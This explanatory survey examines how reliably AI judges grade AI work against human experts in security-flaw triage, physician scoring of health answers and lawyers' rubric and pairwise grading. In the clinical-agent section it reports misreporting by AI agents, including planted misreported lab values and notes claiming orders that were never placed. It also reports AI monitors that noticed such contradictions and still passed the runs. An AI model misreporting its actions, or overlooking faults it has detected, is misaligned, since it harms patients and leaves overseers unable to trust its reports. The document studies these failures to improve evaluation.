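Adding a reviewer from another model family seems to help. One such model found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that agents from the first family had approved. But it may miss some of the same errors they do, and Agarwal now requires an actual test before reporting a security flaw. The evidence for the whole method is limited, because one person ran the campaigns, changed the procedure along the way and didn't test its parts separately. The two cases still show that unanimous agents can be wrong in either direction.

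### Questions that a crash can't answer

Many security flaws never cause a crash. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, sampled 50 recent flaws and classed 40 as semantic, meaning that the code runs normally but does something it shouldn't. In one, a user could cancel someone else's payment. A sanitizer would not detect this because no memory error occurs. Liu and Böhme instead compare a tool's explanation with the published description and patch. This shows whether the tool found the known flaw, but not how many of its other reports are false, since some may describe real flaws that nobody has recorded.

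Crashes also don't show how much a flaw matters. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its models find in open-source software. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. These include real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code isn't normally reachable or the project doesn't try to prevent that kind of attack. The share of findings that maintainers consider worth their time could therefore be much lower.

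Severity ratings have been less accurate. Earlier in the same program, outside researchers assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, according to *SoK* (2026), but only 62.4% as high or critical, according to TechRadar. The model had therefore overrated about three in ten of the real flaws. The sample could reveal only overrating, because it excluded findings the model had rated low.

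In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) checked whether models overrated or underrated the severity of 240 reports for which the vendor and the reporter had agreed on a level. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right level for 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports. Most of the models are now old, so the accuracy figures may not apply to current ones, but one likely cause of the overrating could persist. The reports describe what a flaw might lead to, and their writers usually earn more when the severity is higher, so a judge that relies on the report can overrate a flaw that the writer has exaggerated.

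The experts' ratings are also uncertain. Feng and colleagues examined four reports that each had two published severity ratings, and the two ratings differed for three of them. They chose these reports as examples, so three in four is not an estimate of how often experts disagree.

### Which verdict should be final

Running the software should determine whether it does what a finding claims. If a claimed flaw requires two responses to differ and a sound test shows that they are identical, the judge should reject the finding, however many agents support it. A failed attempt to trigger a flaw is much weaker evidence against it, because someone else may find an input that works, as happened with lcms2. A successful test counts as evidence of a particular flaw only after comparison with a patched build and with harmless input.

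An AI judge is most useful for deciding which flaw caused a crash when the evidence is too varied for a fixed rule. It should have the results of the runs and a precise description of the target, and experts should check a sample of its verdicts by reaching their own first. Experts should spend their remaining time on cases where graders disagree. In GPT-5.5's Linux run, the judge and the two rules disagreed on 66 of the 137 flaws, and every error, according to the final labels, was among those 66. Agreement was a better sign of correctness here than among Agarwal's reviewers, probably because the three graders worked in different ways and all had evidence from running the software.

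Experts should decide whether a flaw is reachable in practice, how serious it is, and whether behavior that causes no crash violates the software's security rules. Maintainers have the final say on what their project is meant to protect against. Anthropic regards the number of patches maintainers release as a more reliable but much slower measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings. By November 2, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The number of patches also depends on how much time maintainers have, so an unpatched finding can't yet be used as a negative label for training or testing a judge.

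## Physicians grading health answers

Developers can't test a health answer by running it, as they can a code patch, so they usually ask physicians whether it is good. The largest record of how physicians judge such answers comes from HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer, and 262 physicians contributed to it.

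### How HealthBench scores an answer

Each conversation has its own rubric, written by physicians. A criterion describes something the answer should do or avoid, and carries between −10 and +10 points. An AI judge, originally GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns "met" or "not met". For a criterion with negative points, "met" means that the answer has the fault. The score for a conversation is

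$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all the criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

Suppose a rubric adds 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, adds 5 for listing warning signs, and subtracts 4 for suggesting that the user drive to the hospital. An answer that recommends the ambulance, skips the warning signs and mentions driving as an alternative scores (9 − 4)/14, or 36%.

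OpenAI checked its judge, GPT-4.1, on 34 "consensus criteria", which are general enough to apply to many conversations. For this check, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer. Exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts, and OpenAI concluded that it agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

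### What parity with physicians establishes

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians split on 22.5% of the cases and that 77.0% of all verdicts were "met". If we assume that two physicians graded every case, we can use these two figures to estimate how well different kinds of grader would do.

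| Grader | Agreement with individual physicians | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 77% | 0.44 |
| Another physician | 78% | 0.68 |
| Right on every unanimous case, "not met" on every split | 89% | 0.86 |

The first row shows why OpenAI used macro F1 rather than percent agreement. The same figures give a kappa of only about 0.36 between two physicians.

No grader can reach 100%, because when two physicians disagree, any verdict contradicts one of them. The last row, about 0.86, is roughly the best any grader could do. The judge's 0.709 is far enough below this cap to leave a lot of room for improvement, though Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the cap largely explains the score.

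Parity with physicians also allows many clear errors. If a judge agreed with individual physicians 77.5% of the time, the same rate at which they agree with each other, 11.25 points of that would come from the cases where two physicians disagree, because the judge always matches one of them. The other 66.25 points would have to come from the 77.5% of cases where both physicians agree. The judge would therefore contradict both physicians in about one in seven of those cases.

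The HealthBench result supports using the judge in place of one more physician from the same pool. It doesn't show that the judge is as good as a panel, that the physicians were right, or that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as physicians. A single judge's errors are more likely to be systematic than those of 186 people.

### Where the disagreement lies

Borgohain and Mariathas wanted to know what drives the splits, so they first measured how much the "met" and "not met" verdicts vary and divided that variance among three sources.

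| Source | Share of variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Individual case | 81.8% | Everything else about this answer, this criterion and this reading of it |

The small share for physicians means they were about equally strict overall. They can still disagree often, because two physicians who each mark 77% of cases as met may choose different cases. Removing the verdicts of seven physicians who were unusually inconsistent with the rest lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so excluding outliers does not fix the disagreement.

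The 81.8% attributed to individual cases is a share of the variation in verdicts, not of the disagreement between physicians. Part of it arises because some answers are better than others and both physicians can tell. The split rate can be used to roughly separate this part from disagreement. If two physicians split on 22.5% of cases, the average variance within a case is half of that, 0.1125, or about 62% of the total variance of 0.1807. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 60 points for physicians who read the same case differently. The remaining 22 points or so of the 81.8% are differences between cases that the physicians agreed about.

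Borgohain and Mariathas also analyzed the splits directly and found little that predicted them. The criterion explained only 4–7% of the variation in whether physicians split. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians split. A model given a numerical summary of the full text of each case predicted splits no better than chance.

Some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed earlier. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading health answers are similarly inconsistent, adding more of them per case would help, though it would help less if they hold stable but different views.

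### Borderline answers and missing context

Two things did make splits more likely. One was answer quality, measured by the share of verdicts that were "met". Physicians split on 1.9% of cases for answers that nearly everyone passed, and on 38.5% for answers with a pass rate below one half. The fitted curve is an inverted U, with fewer splits on clearly good and clearly bad answers than on those in between. This pattern follows partly from how quality is measured, because an answer can't have a middling pass rate unless some verdicts differ. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out of its own quality measure, quality still predicted splits but explained only 3% of the variation.

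The other was missing information. Physicians had separately tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Reducible uncertainty would go away with more information, for example when a user asks about a dose without giving the patient's age. Irreducible uncertainty remains even with all the facts, because medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Split rate | Odds ratio |
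|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the chance of a split divided by the chance of no split. They are 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 when information is missing and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 when it isn't, a ratio of about 2.55.

Real medical uncertainty makes no difference to how much physicians agree, likely because those who know a question is unsettled can still agree that a good answer should say so. When the patient's age is missing, however, one physician may want the answer to ask for it and another may accept a sensible assumption.

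This suggests that benchmark designers could reduce disagreement by giving more context, but probably only modestly. The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits, and the interval for irreducible uncertainty (0.82 to 1.25) does not rule out a small effect. The comparison seems to come from only one of HealthBench's seven themes, hedging, because the three rates average to that theme's overall split rate of 19.2%. Different prompts may also be graded on different criteria, so adding a missing age to a prompt might not lower its split rate to 13%.

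### Parity depends on the sample and the criteria

Other groups have repeated OpenAI's check with newer judges, and their results conflict on whether the judges or the physicians score higher. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B on all 29,511 cases. The model reached a macro F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians scored against one another. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted some HealthBench conversations for Japan, tested its judges on the 52 conversations that overlapped with the same data, covering 412 cases. Its judges reached 0.667–0.674, compared with 0.728 for the physicians.

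The judges did only slightly worse on the smaller sample. Most of the reversal came from the physicians agreeing with each other more, and with so few conversations, some of that could be chance. Still, a claim that a judge "matches physicians" depends on how much the physicians in the sample agreed, so a developer can't assume it holds for a different set of conversations.

Gemma-4-31B's success in the comparison with physicians may not even carry over to the rest of HealthBench. OpenAI reported a score of 53.0 for its model gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran the same model at the same reasoning effort, Gemma gave it 59.9, and a smaller judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave the same answers 69.3. The physicians had checked only the consensus criteria, on which Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1. Gemma was more lenient on the criteria written for individual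 conversations.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites a similar parity result from MedHELM, a collection of 121 medical tasks. A jury of models agreed with clinicians at an intraclass correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the jury's small advantage to consistency rather than better judgment.

### What adjudication gains

An obvious remedy for frequent disagreement between two physicians is to have them or their colleagues settle each dispute. Hisada and colleagues show that HealthBench's rubrics needed this, since more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original rubrics and had nothing to do with Japan.

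In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother taking the antidepressant sertraline asks how to feel less groggy. The rubric awarded 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses when fatigue builds up, but deducted 10 for recommending such changes without telling her to consult her psychiatrist. Several physicians wrote criteria for the same conversation, and nobody reconciled them. Even a judge that applied both criteria perfectly and agreed with every physician who graded them would produce a meaningless score. The Japanese reviewers replaced the 7-point reward with a 10-point penalty because stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse.

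A criterion that is right in one country can also be wrong in another. One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its rubric, translated into Japanese, still gave 9 points for naming Brazilian emergency numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the Japanese user to call 119 and scored 0.51. The same answer scored 0.84 under a rubric adapted for Japan. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the translated criterion and 48 met the adapted one.

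In conversations that needed no changes, adapting a criterion changed 17.7% of the verdicts on identical answers, while having the judge regrade with unchanged criteria changed 7.3%. The ranking of the 18 models still barely moved, because errors in both directions partly canceled out. A developer who only wants to rank models might therefore never notice faulty criteria, but training a model on the individual verdicts would teach it the faults.

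The rubrics in OpenAI's second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, go through three phases of adjudication. The benchmark has 525 conversations between clinicians and a model, each with its own physician-written rubric, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from physicians trying to make models fail, and that OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

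The reported scores are adjusted for length, which matters because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same questions, and both scored higher when they wrote more. OpenAI's adjustment for the original HealthBench subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied it to a model they had trained on medical data, the model's gain fell from 10 points to 4.6.

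### What adjudication hides

Adjudicated labels can make an AI judge look better than any physician. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians decide whether one answer from each of their Japanese conversations met each criterion. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements, which produced 997 final labels.

| Comparison | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The two physicians with each other | 0.756 |
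| Nine AI judges with the final labels | 0.795–0.851 |
| First physician with the final labels | 0.858 |
| Second physician with the final labels | 0.898 |

Both physicians agreed with the final labels more closely than any of the nine judges did. Hisada and colleagues point out that every judge's agreement with those labels was higher than the physicians' agreement with each other, but the latter compares each physician with a single colleague, whose mistakes also lower the score.

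That comparison isn't fair either, because the physicians helped make the labels, as the annotators did in the smartphone study. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items. On the rest, the final label had to match one physician's, which adds 12.2 points to their average score and brings it to 87.8%. This is the average of their actual scores, 0.858 and 0.898. The physicians would therefore have about the same lead over the judges if the adjudicators had settled every dispute at random.

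It is fairer to score each physician against a reference made without that physician. Zhao and colleagues did this with 1,296 verdicts on answers about real laboratory reports. They compared their judge with the majority of three physicians, and each physician with the other two, using a fourth to break ties. The judge reached a macro F1 of 0.930, and the physicians averaged 0.904. This is better evidence than HealthBench's that a judge performs as well as physicians, though all the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

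Agreement was also far higher than in HealthBench. Zhao and colleagues split their rubrics into small criteria that a grader can decide separately, and linked each medical claim to a source passage. Both steps probably raised agreement, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. Agreement was lower on criteria about whether an answer had applied evidence correctly to the patient, where kappa was 0.48–0.69 for individual physicians and 0.70 for the judge.

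Adjudication hides which labels were disputed, so a judge that sides with the overruled physicians on a close call is penalized as much as one that misses an obvious overdose. Dropping the disputed items hides the disagreement more completely. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had 1,325 pairs of answers that at least two clinicians had compared, and validated their judge on the 576 pairs where the clinicians were unanimous. The judge's kappa with the clinicians was 0.60 on those pairs and 0.36 on all 1,325, slightly above the 0.31 for an individual clinician. The higher figure covers only the easy comparisons, which were fewer than half of the total. When clinicians were asked only which answer was safer, their agreement with one another was 0.31, the lowest of the five aspects they rated.

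Disputes may also explain why physicians scored lower than GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Professional. According to The Decoder, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 when it ran in OpenAI's product for clinicians. The physicians' answers may have been incomplete, or the rubrics may include points that one group of physicians eventually agreed on but other competent physicians wouldn't think to mention. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, but publishing the physicians' original verdicts alongside the final ones would help.

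Physicians can also agree on a wrong judgment. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating expert opinion as ground truth makes it hard to recognize a model that outperforms the experts. They want evaluations to use the recorded outcomes of real patients. Outcomes could settle some disputes about treatment, but physicians or patients would still have to judge whether an answer was clear or included the right question.

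### Agents that work in patient records

All these checks concern written answers. There is much less evidence on judges of long agent runs, in which an agent might look up laboratory results, order a drug and write a note in a hospital's record system. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) classes nine of its 49 studies as work on building agents or multi-agent systems. Some of these had clinicians check the judge, but the panels were small, with two psychologists in one study and seven physicians in another.

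*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks from real consultations, with 670 checkpoints in total. Programs check the record to see whether the agent placed the right order, and a model grades clinical reasoning and notes against a rubric. The two best agents often wrote the correct action in the note but never placed the order, and a judge that read only the note could easily pass such a run. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks and checkpoints, which supports the rubrics but doesn't measure how accurately the judge applies them.

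Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested judges directly with the planted-fault method that Mohammadi used for support agents. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs in a simulated record system and made 416 copies with one fault each, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight judges graded the originals and the copies. The table gives the share of faulty copies they flagged minus the share of matching originals they flagged, averaged over the judges.

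| What the judge received | Fault leaves the final answer unchanged | Fault changes the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Seeing the record's responses helped judges most, because they can't tell that an agent misreported a potassium level without knowing the real one. Judges had more trouble catching misreported values when they also saw the agent's reasoning, possibly because it sounded convincing. Sometimes they noticed the error and let it pass. In a sample of 40 runs that judges had called safe, they acknowledged in nine of their explanations that the reported value contradicted the record.

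MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 tuned for medicine, was a worse judge than the general model. It missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Like the state check in customer service, it examines only the order, not how the agent decided on it. A separate program that checks for required steps caught all 38 but missed every wrong medical code. Counting a run as faulty if either this program or a majority of the judges flagged it caught 97% of the faults.

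That figure is probably too optimistic for real use. The tasks were short, and Ghafouri wrote rules for the program that match several of the planted faults, so it was bound to catch those. Physicians wrote the benchmark's original tasks, but no clinician reviewed how severe the planted faults were. Real faults may also be much rarer than planted ones. If one run in 100 had a fault, only about a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

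## Practising lawyers scoring with rubrics and comparing in pairs

Legal work, like health answers, needs expert graders. Even the outcome of a case is a poor measure of a brief, because a side with a strong brief can still lose if the facts are bad. Lawyers can score one piece of work against a rubric, or compare two pieces and choose the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had the same group of lawyers do both.

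The 30 tasks and their expert-written rubrics came from the legal AI company Harvey. One task was to review a contract for terms that a change of ownership would trigger, and another was to write questions for potential jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task at three levels, with instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities at once, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. On each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs. The lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

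Yang and colleagues then measured how well each method recovered the intended order of the levels.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments that favor the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The first row overstates the gap between the methods for a single judgment. Each pair of levels received about 17 choices per task. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 choices is right about 93% of the time. The lawyers' pooled choices put two levels in the intended order 91% of the time.

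Pooling improved the rubric scores much less. They put two levels in the intended order 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding lawyers won't help if the rubric doesn't separate the levels, and these rubrics barely did. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The higher-level answer earned more points in roughly 13.5% of comparisons and fewer in 11%.

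### What the intended order measures

The "true" order in this study comes from instructions that the researchers gave to a model. This avoids defining quality by either of the methods under test, but the order is still the researchers' choice. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience found the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighboring levels in 136 of 200 comparisons. The researchers rejected setups with agreement of up to 90% because they didn't want the comparisons to be too easy.

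The instructions also changed how much the model wrote. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer answer would have recovered the order almost perfectly, and far better than the lawyers did, so recovering it is weak evidence of good legal judgment.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length directly. Twelve lawyers returned to judge 300 of their earlier pairs, but now Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. Excellent answers had won 70.3% of these pairs before and now won 43.7%. Let $L$ be the advantage associated with being longer and $Q$ the advantage from everything else. If reversing the lengths reverses only $L$, then

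$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About two thirds of the lawyers' preference for excellent answers was therefore associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share that remains.

If the same proportion holds for the whole study, the pairwise figure of 66.9% would fall to about 56% with length balanced, close to the 54.2% for rubric scores. This comparison may be biased against pairwise choices, because nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, and longer answers may have collected more rubric points too. Length can also be part of quality, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one omits. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers in other ways.

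The seven lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose the higher-level answer only 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. Senior lawyers may value something the instructions didn't capture, such as brevity, but seven people are too few to establish this.

### AI judges using both methods

All eight AI judges in the study also recovered the order better by comparing pairs than by scoring with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favored the higher level in 89.0% of pairs, but its rubric scores did so in only 46.5% of comparisons. Its result on pairs was higher than the lawyers' 66.9%, but a judge that simply liked long answers more than lawyers do would also have beaten them.

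GPT-5.4 gave excellent answers the lowest average total when it scored with rubrics. The average points it awarded rose with the level, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3. But the rubrics also deduct points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material, and its deductions rose more, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, probably because longer answers contain more to penalize. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of levels that GPT-5.4 ordered as intended from 37% to 71%, but made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

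Recovering the intended order is also different from agreeing with lawyers. The average rank correlation between GPT-5.4's ordering of the levels and the lawyers' was 0.375 with pairs and 0.200 with rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini matched the lawyers better, at 0.611 and 0.242. Surface features such as word count and the number of headings predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the lawyers' choices and 0.57 for GPT-5.4's, so the smaller model's closer match may not reflect better legal judgment.

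The lawyers also agreed little with one another. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favored the same level 55.3% of the time. They would agree about as often if each chose independently and favored the higher level two times in three. The two had usually read different versions of the answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Three attorneys and three candidate judges

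*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces disagreement about quality by using only questions with objective answers. In one, a haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers, the compressors fail and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The agent has to determine whether the company can stop paying the lessor. Practicing attorneys wrote all 413 questions, which have an average of 9.4 criteria each.

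Before grading any agents, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three candidate judges score the same 341 criteria, drawn from 45 answers to 15 questions. The attorneys' majority verdict, which passed 67.7% of the criteria, was the reference standard. The paper reports each judge's errors as shares of all the criteria, and the table converts these to false positive and false negative rates.

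| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate | Criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 17% | 10% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 9% | 14% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 10% | 15% | 60.7% |

The attorneys' own agreement was 83.4%, with a kappa of 0.644, so all three judges exceeded it. The meaning of this comparison depends on whom each attorney was compared with. The paper's text describes the figure as agreement with the attorneys' majority, but its results table describes it as agreement between pairs of attorneys. The table is more likely to be right. If each attorney had matched the majority only 83.4% of the time on average, the three would have split two to one on half of the criteria, which would be surprising for questions chosen because attorneys can agree on the answer.

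If the figure is for pairs, the judges had an easier comparison than the attorneys, because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. Two attorneys who each independently get 9.1% of the criteria wrong will agree 83.4% of the time, as they did here. A majority of three such attorneys will be right 97.7% of the time, and a fourth, equally accurate attorney would match it on 89.0% of the criteria. The judges matched the majority on 86.5–87.4%, so they would be slightly worse than another attorney despite exceeding the published baseline.

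The judges look better if the attorneys disagreed only on ambiguous criteria, where each was effectively guessing. In that case, a fourth attorney would match the majority only 83.4% of the time. Evaluators can't tell from the calibration where the true rate lies between these extremes. A fourth attorney's verdicts would settle the question, because evaluators could compare that attorney and the judge with the same majority.

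Gemini had the highest kappa, but Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were more balanced. It passed nearly the same share of criteria as the attorneys did, whereas the other two were clearly stricter. Balanced errors matter for a benchmark that estimates how often agents succeed. A law firm that wants to keep faulty research away from clients might prefer Gemini, which wrongly accepted about half as many unmet criteria as GPT-5.4.

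Drozdov and colleagues also conclude that the judges weren't lenient toward models from their own provider, because each judge agreed least with the attorneys on those models. But a judge that was too lenient toward those models would also disagree with the attorneys about them. The direction of the disagreements would be better evidence.

### How errors add up under all-pass grading

Legal Research Bench uses all-pass grading and requires an answer's citations to be valid. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points but was fully correct on only 42.9% of the questions.

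Harvey applies the same rule to much longer rubrics. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced 1,250 tasks with more than 75,000 criteria, about 60 per task. Each task gives the agent a short instruction, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and a folder of client documents. In one task, a client plans to buy a fictional software company for $458 million, and the agent has to find contract terms that the purchase would trigger. The documents contain nine planted issues, and the rubric's 57 criteria cover the facts, the severity of each issue, the money at stake and the recommended action.

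Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed one could change the economics of the deal or surface after it closes. This is a reasonable standard for the work, but it is demanding on the judge. If the judge wrongly fails a share $e$ of the criteria that an answer meets, and these errors are independent, a perfect answer to a task with $n$ criteria passes with probability

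$$(1-e)^n$$

| Share of met criteria wrongly failed | 9 criteria | 20 criteria | 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 67% | 30% |
| 7% | 52% | 23% | 1.3% |
| 10.3% (GPT-5.4 in Legal Research Bench) | 37% | 11% | 0.1% |

False positives don't build up in this way, because an answer with five unmet criteria passes only if the judge wrongly accepts all five. With long rubrics, independent errors therefore mostly lower scores, and even a small false negative rate can make good agents look incapable.

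Real judges' errors are evidently less damaging than this. In November, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reported that the top model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 27.1% of 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. If those tasks also have about 60 criteria each and the judges' errors are independent, the judges can't have wrongly failed much more than 2% of met criteria, even if every answer was perfect.

Correlated errors do less damage because they are concentrated in a few answers. Vals AI found an example in tasks that require tracked changes to a document. The software that passed submissions to the judges had dropped the tracking, so the judges couldn't see what an agent had inserted or deleted. Such a bug can make one answer fail many criteria at once without affecting answers to other tasks. In the extreme case, where a judge wrongly fails either all of an answer's criteria or none of them,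 a judge with a 7% error rate fails only 7% of perfect answers.

Errors that recur on the same criterion are worse, because one criterion that no answer can pass makes the whole task impossible. Harvey has since removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks. If each belonged to a different task, no agent could have scored above 86% before the removal.

Compounding judge errors may also affect comparisons between easy and hard questions. In Legal Research Bench, agents passed 41.8% of questions with six or fewer criteria but only 15.2% of those with 13 or more. Longer rubrics probably belong to harder questions, but accumulated judge errors would produce the same pattern, and the study doesn't separate the two. The effect looks modest in the study's small calibration sample, where GPT-5.4's overall verdict matched the attorneys' on 39 of the 45 answers, partly because an error on one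 criterion doesn't change the verdict when the answer fails another.

All-pass grading also magnifies small differences between agents. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of Harvey's criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6%, a difference of about one criterion per task, but their task pass rates were 27.1% and 16.3%. A judge slightly stricter with one model's style could produce a gap that large, so evaluators need to know the judge's accuracy for each agent as well as overall.

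### Missing comparisons with lawyers

Lawyers wrote the rubrics for Harvey's benchmark, but AI models apply them, and nobody seems to have published how often those models agree with lawyers. Harvey's method uses two AI judges, which were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Vals AI's runs, and averages their task pass rates. Gemini 4 Argon's average of 27.1% corresponds to 65 passes in 240 verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the two judges passed nearly the same tasks or often disagreed.

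Artificial Analysis runs its own version with a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes the judge as well calibrated "against a frontier panel", which appears to mean a group of leading AI models. Calibration against such a panel does not show how closely the judge agrees with lawyers.

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese law, offers a more direct check, and its results suggest caution about all-pass grading. Three legal experts scored answers by six models to 50 questions. The benchmark's judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with the individual experts on 79.4% of the criteria (kappa 0.589) and put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order as the experts did. LexRubric adds up points, so many errors on single criteria cancel out, but under all-pass grading, wrongly marking one criterion as unmet fails the whole task. The study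 doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another.

It would be useful to check Harvey's judges by having several lawyers independently grade every criterion of some complete submissions. Grading scattered criteria from many submissions would measure the judges' error rate, but it wouldn't show whether the errors are concentrated in a few answers, which determines how many good answers fail.

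### The argument for keeping rubrics

In October 2026, Sebastian Nagl of the Technical University of Munich surveyed the evidence in *SoK: Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* and argued for rubrics despite the JudgmentBench result. A rubric sets the standard in advance, so anyone who disagrees with a grade can dispute a specific criterion or how the grader applied it. A bare preference gives no reasons and doesn't establish whether the preferred answer is good enough to use, since the better of two memos may still misstate the law.

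Nagl also questions whether JudgmentBench was a fair test. Its answers got better or worse on all six qualities together, whereas real answers tend to differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture that. Nobody had also validated its rubrics against graded answers. Yang and colleagues partly address the first point with an experiment on answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 still did better when comparing pairs, favoring the stronger answer 58% of the time, compared with 45% when scoring with rubrics. However, no lawyers judged these answers.

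Studies of law exams give rubrics more support. On a German mock exam graded on an 18-point scale, graders' marks for the same script spanned 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one. On four American law-school exams, GPT-5 followed the professors' grades more closely with the professor's rubric than with a bare prompt, and comparing papers in pairs with the rubric brought no further improvement. The advantage of pairwise comparison in JudgmentBench may therefore depend partly on how well its rubrics capture the differences between answers. Nagl, who develops rubric judges himself, doesn't claim that exam results carry over to memos or contracts.

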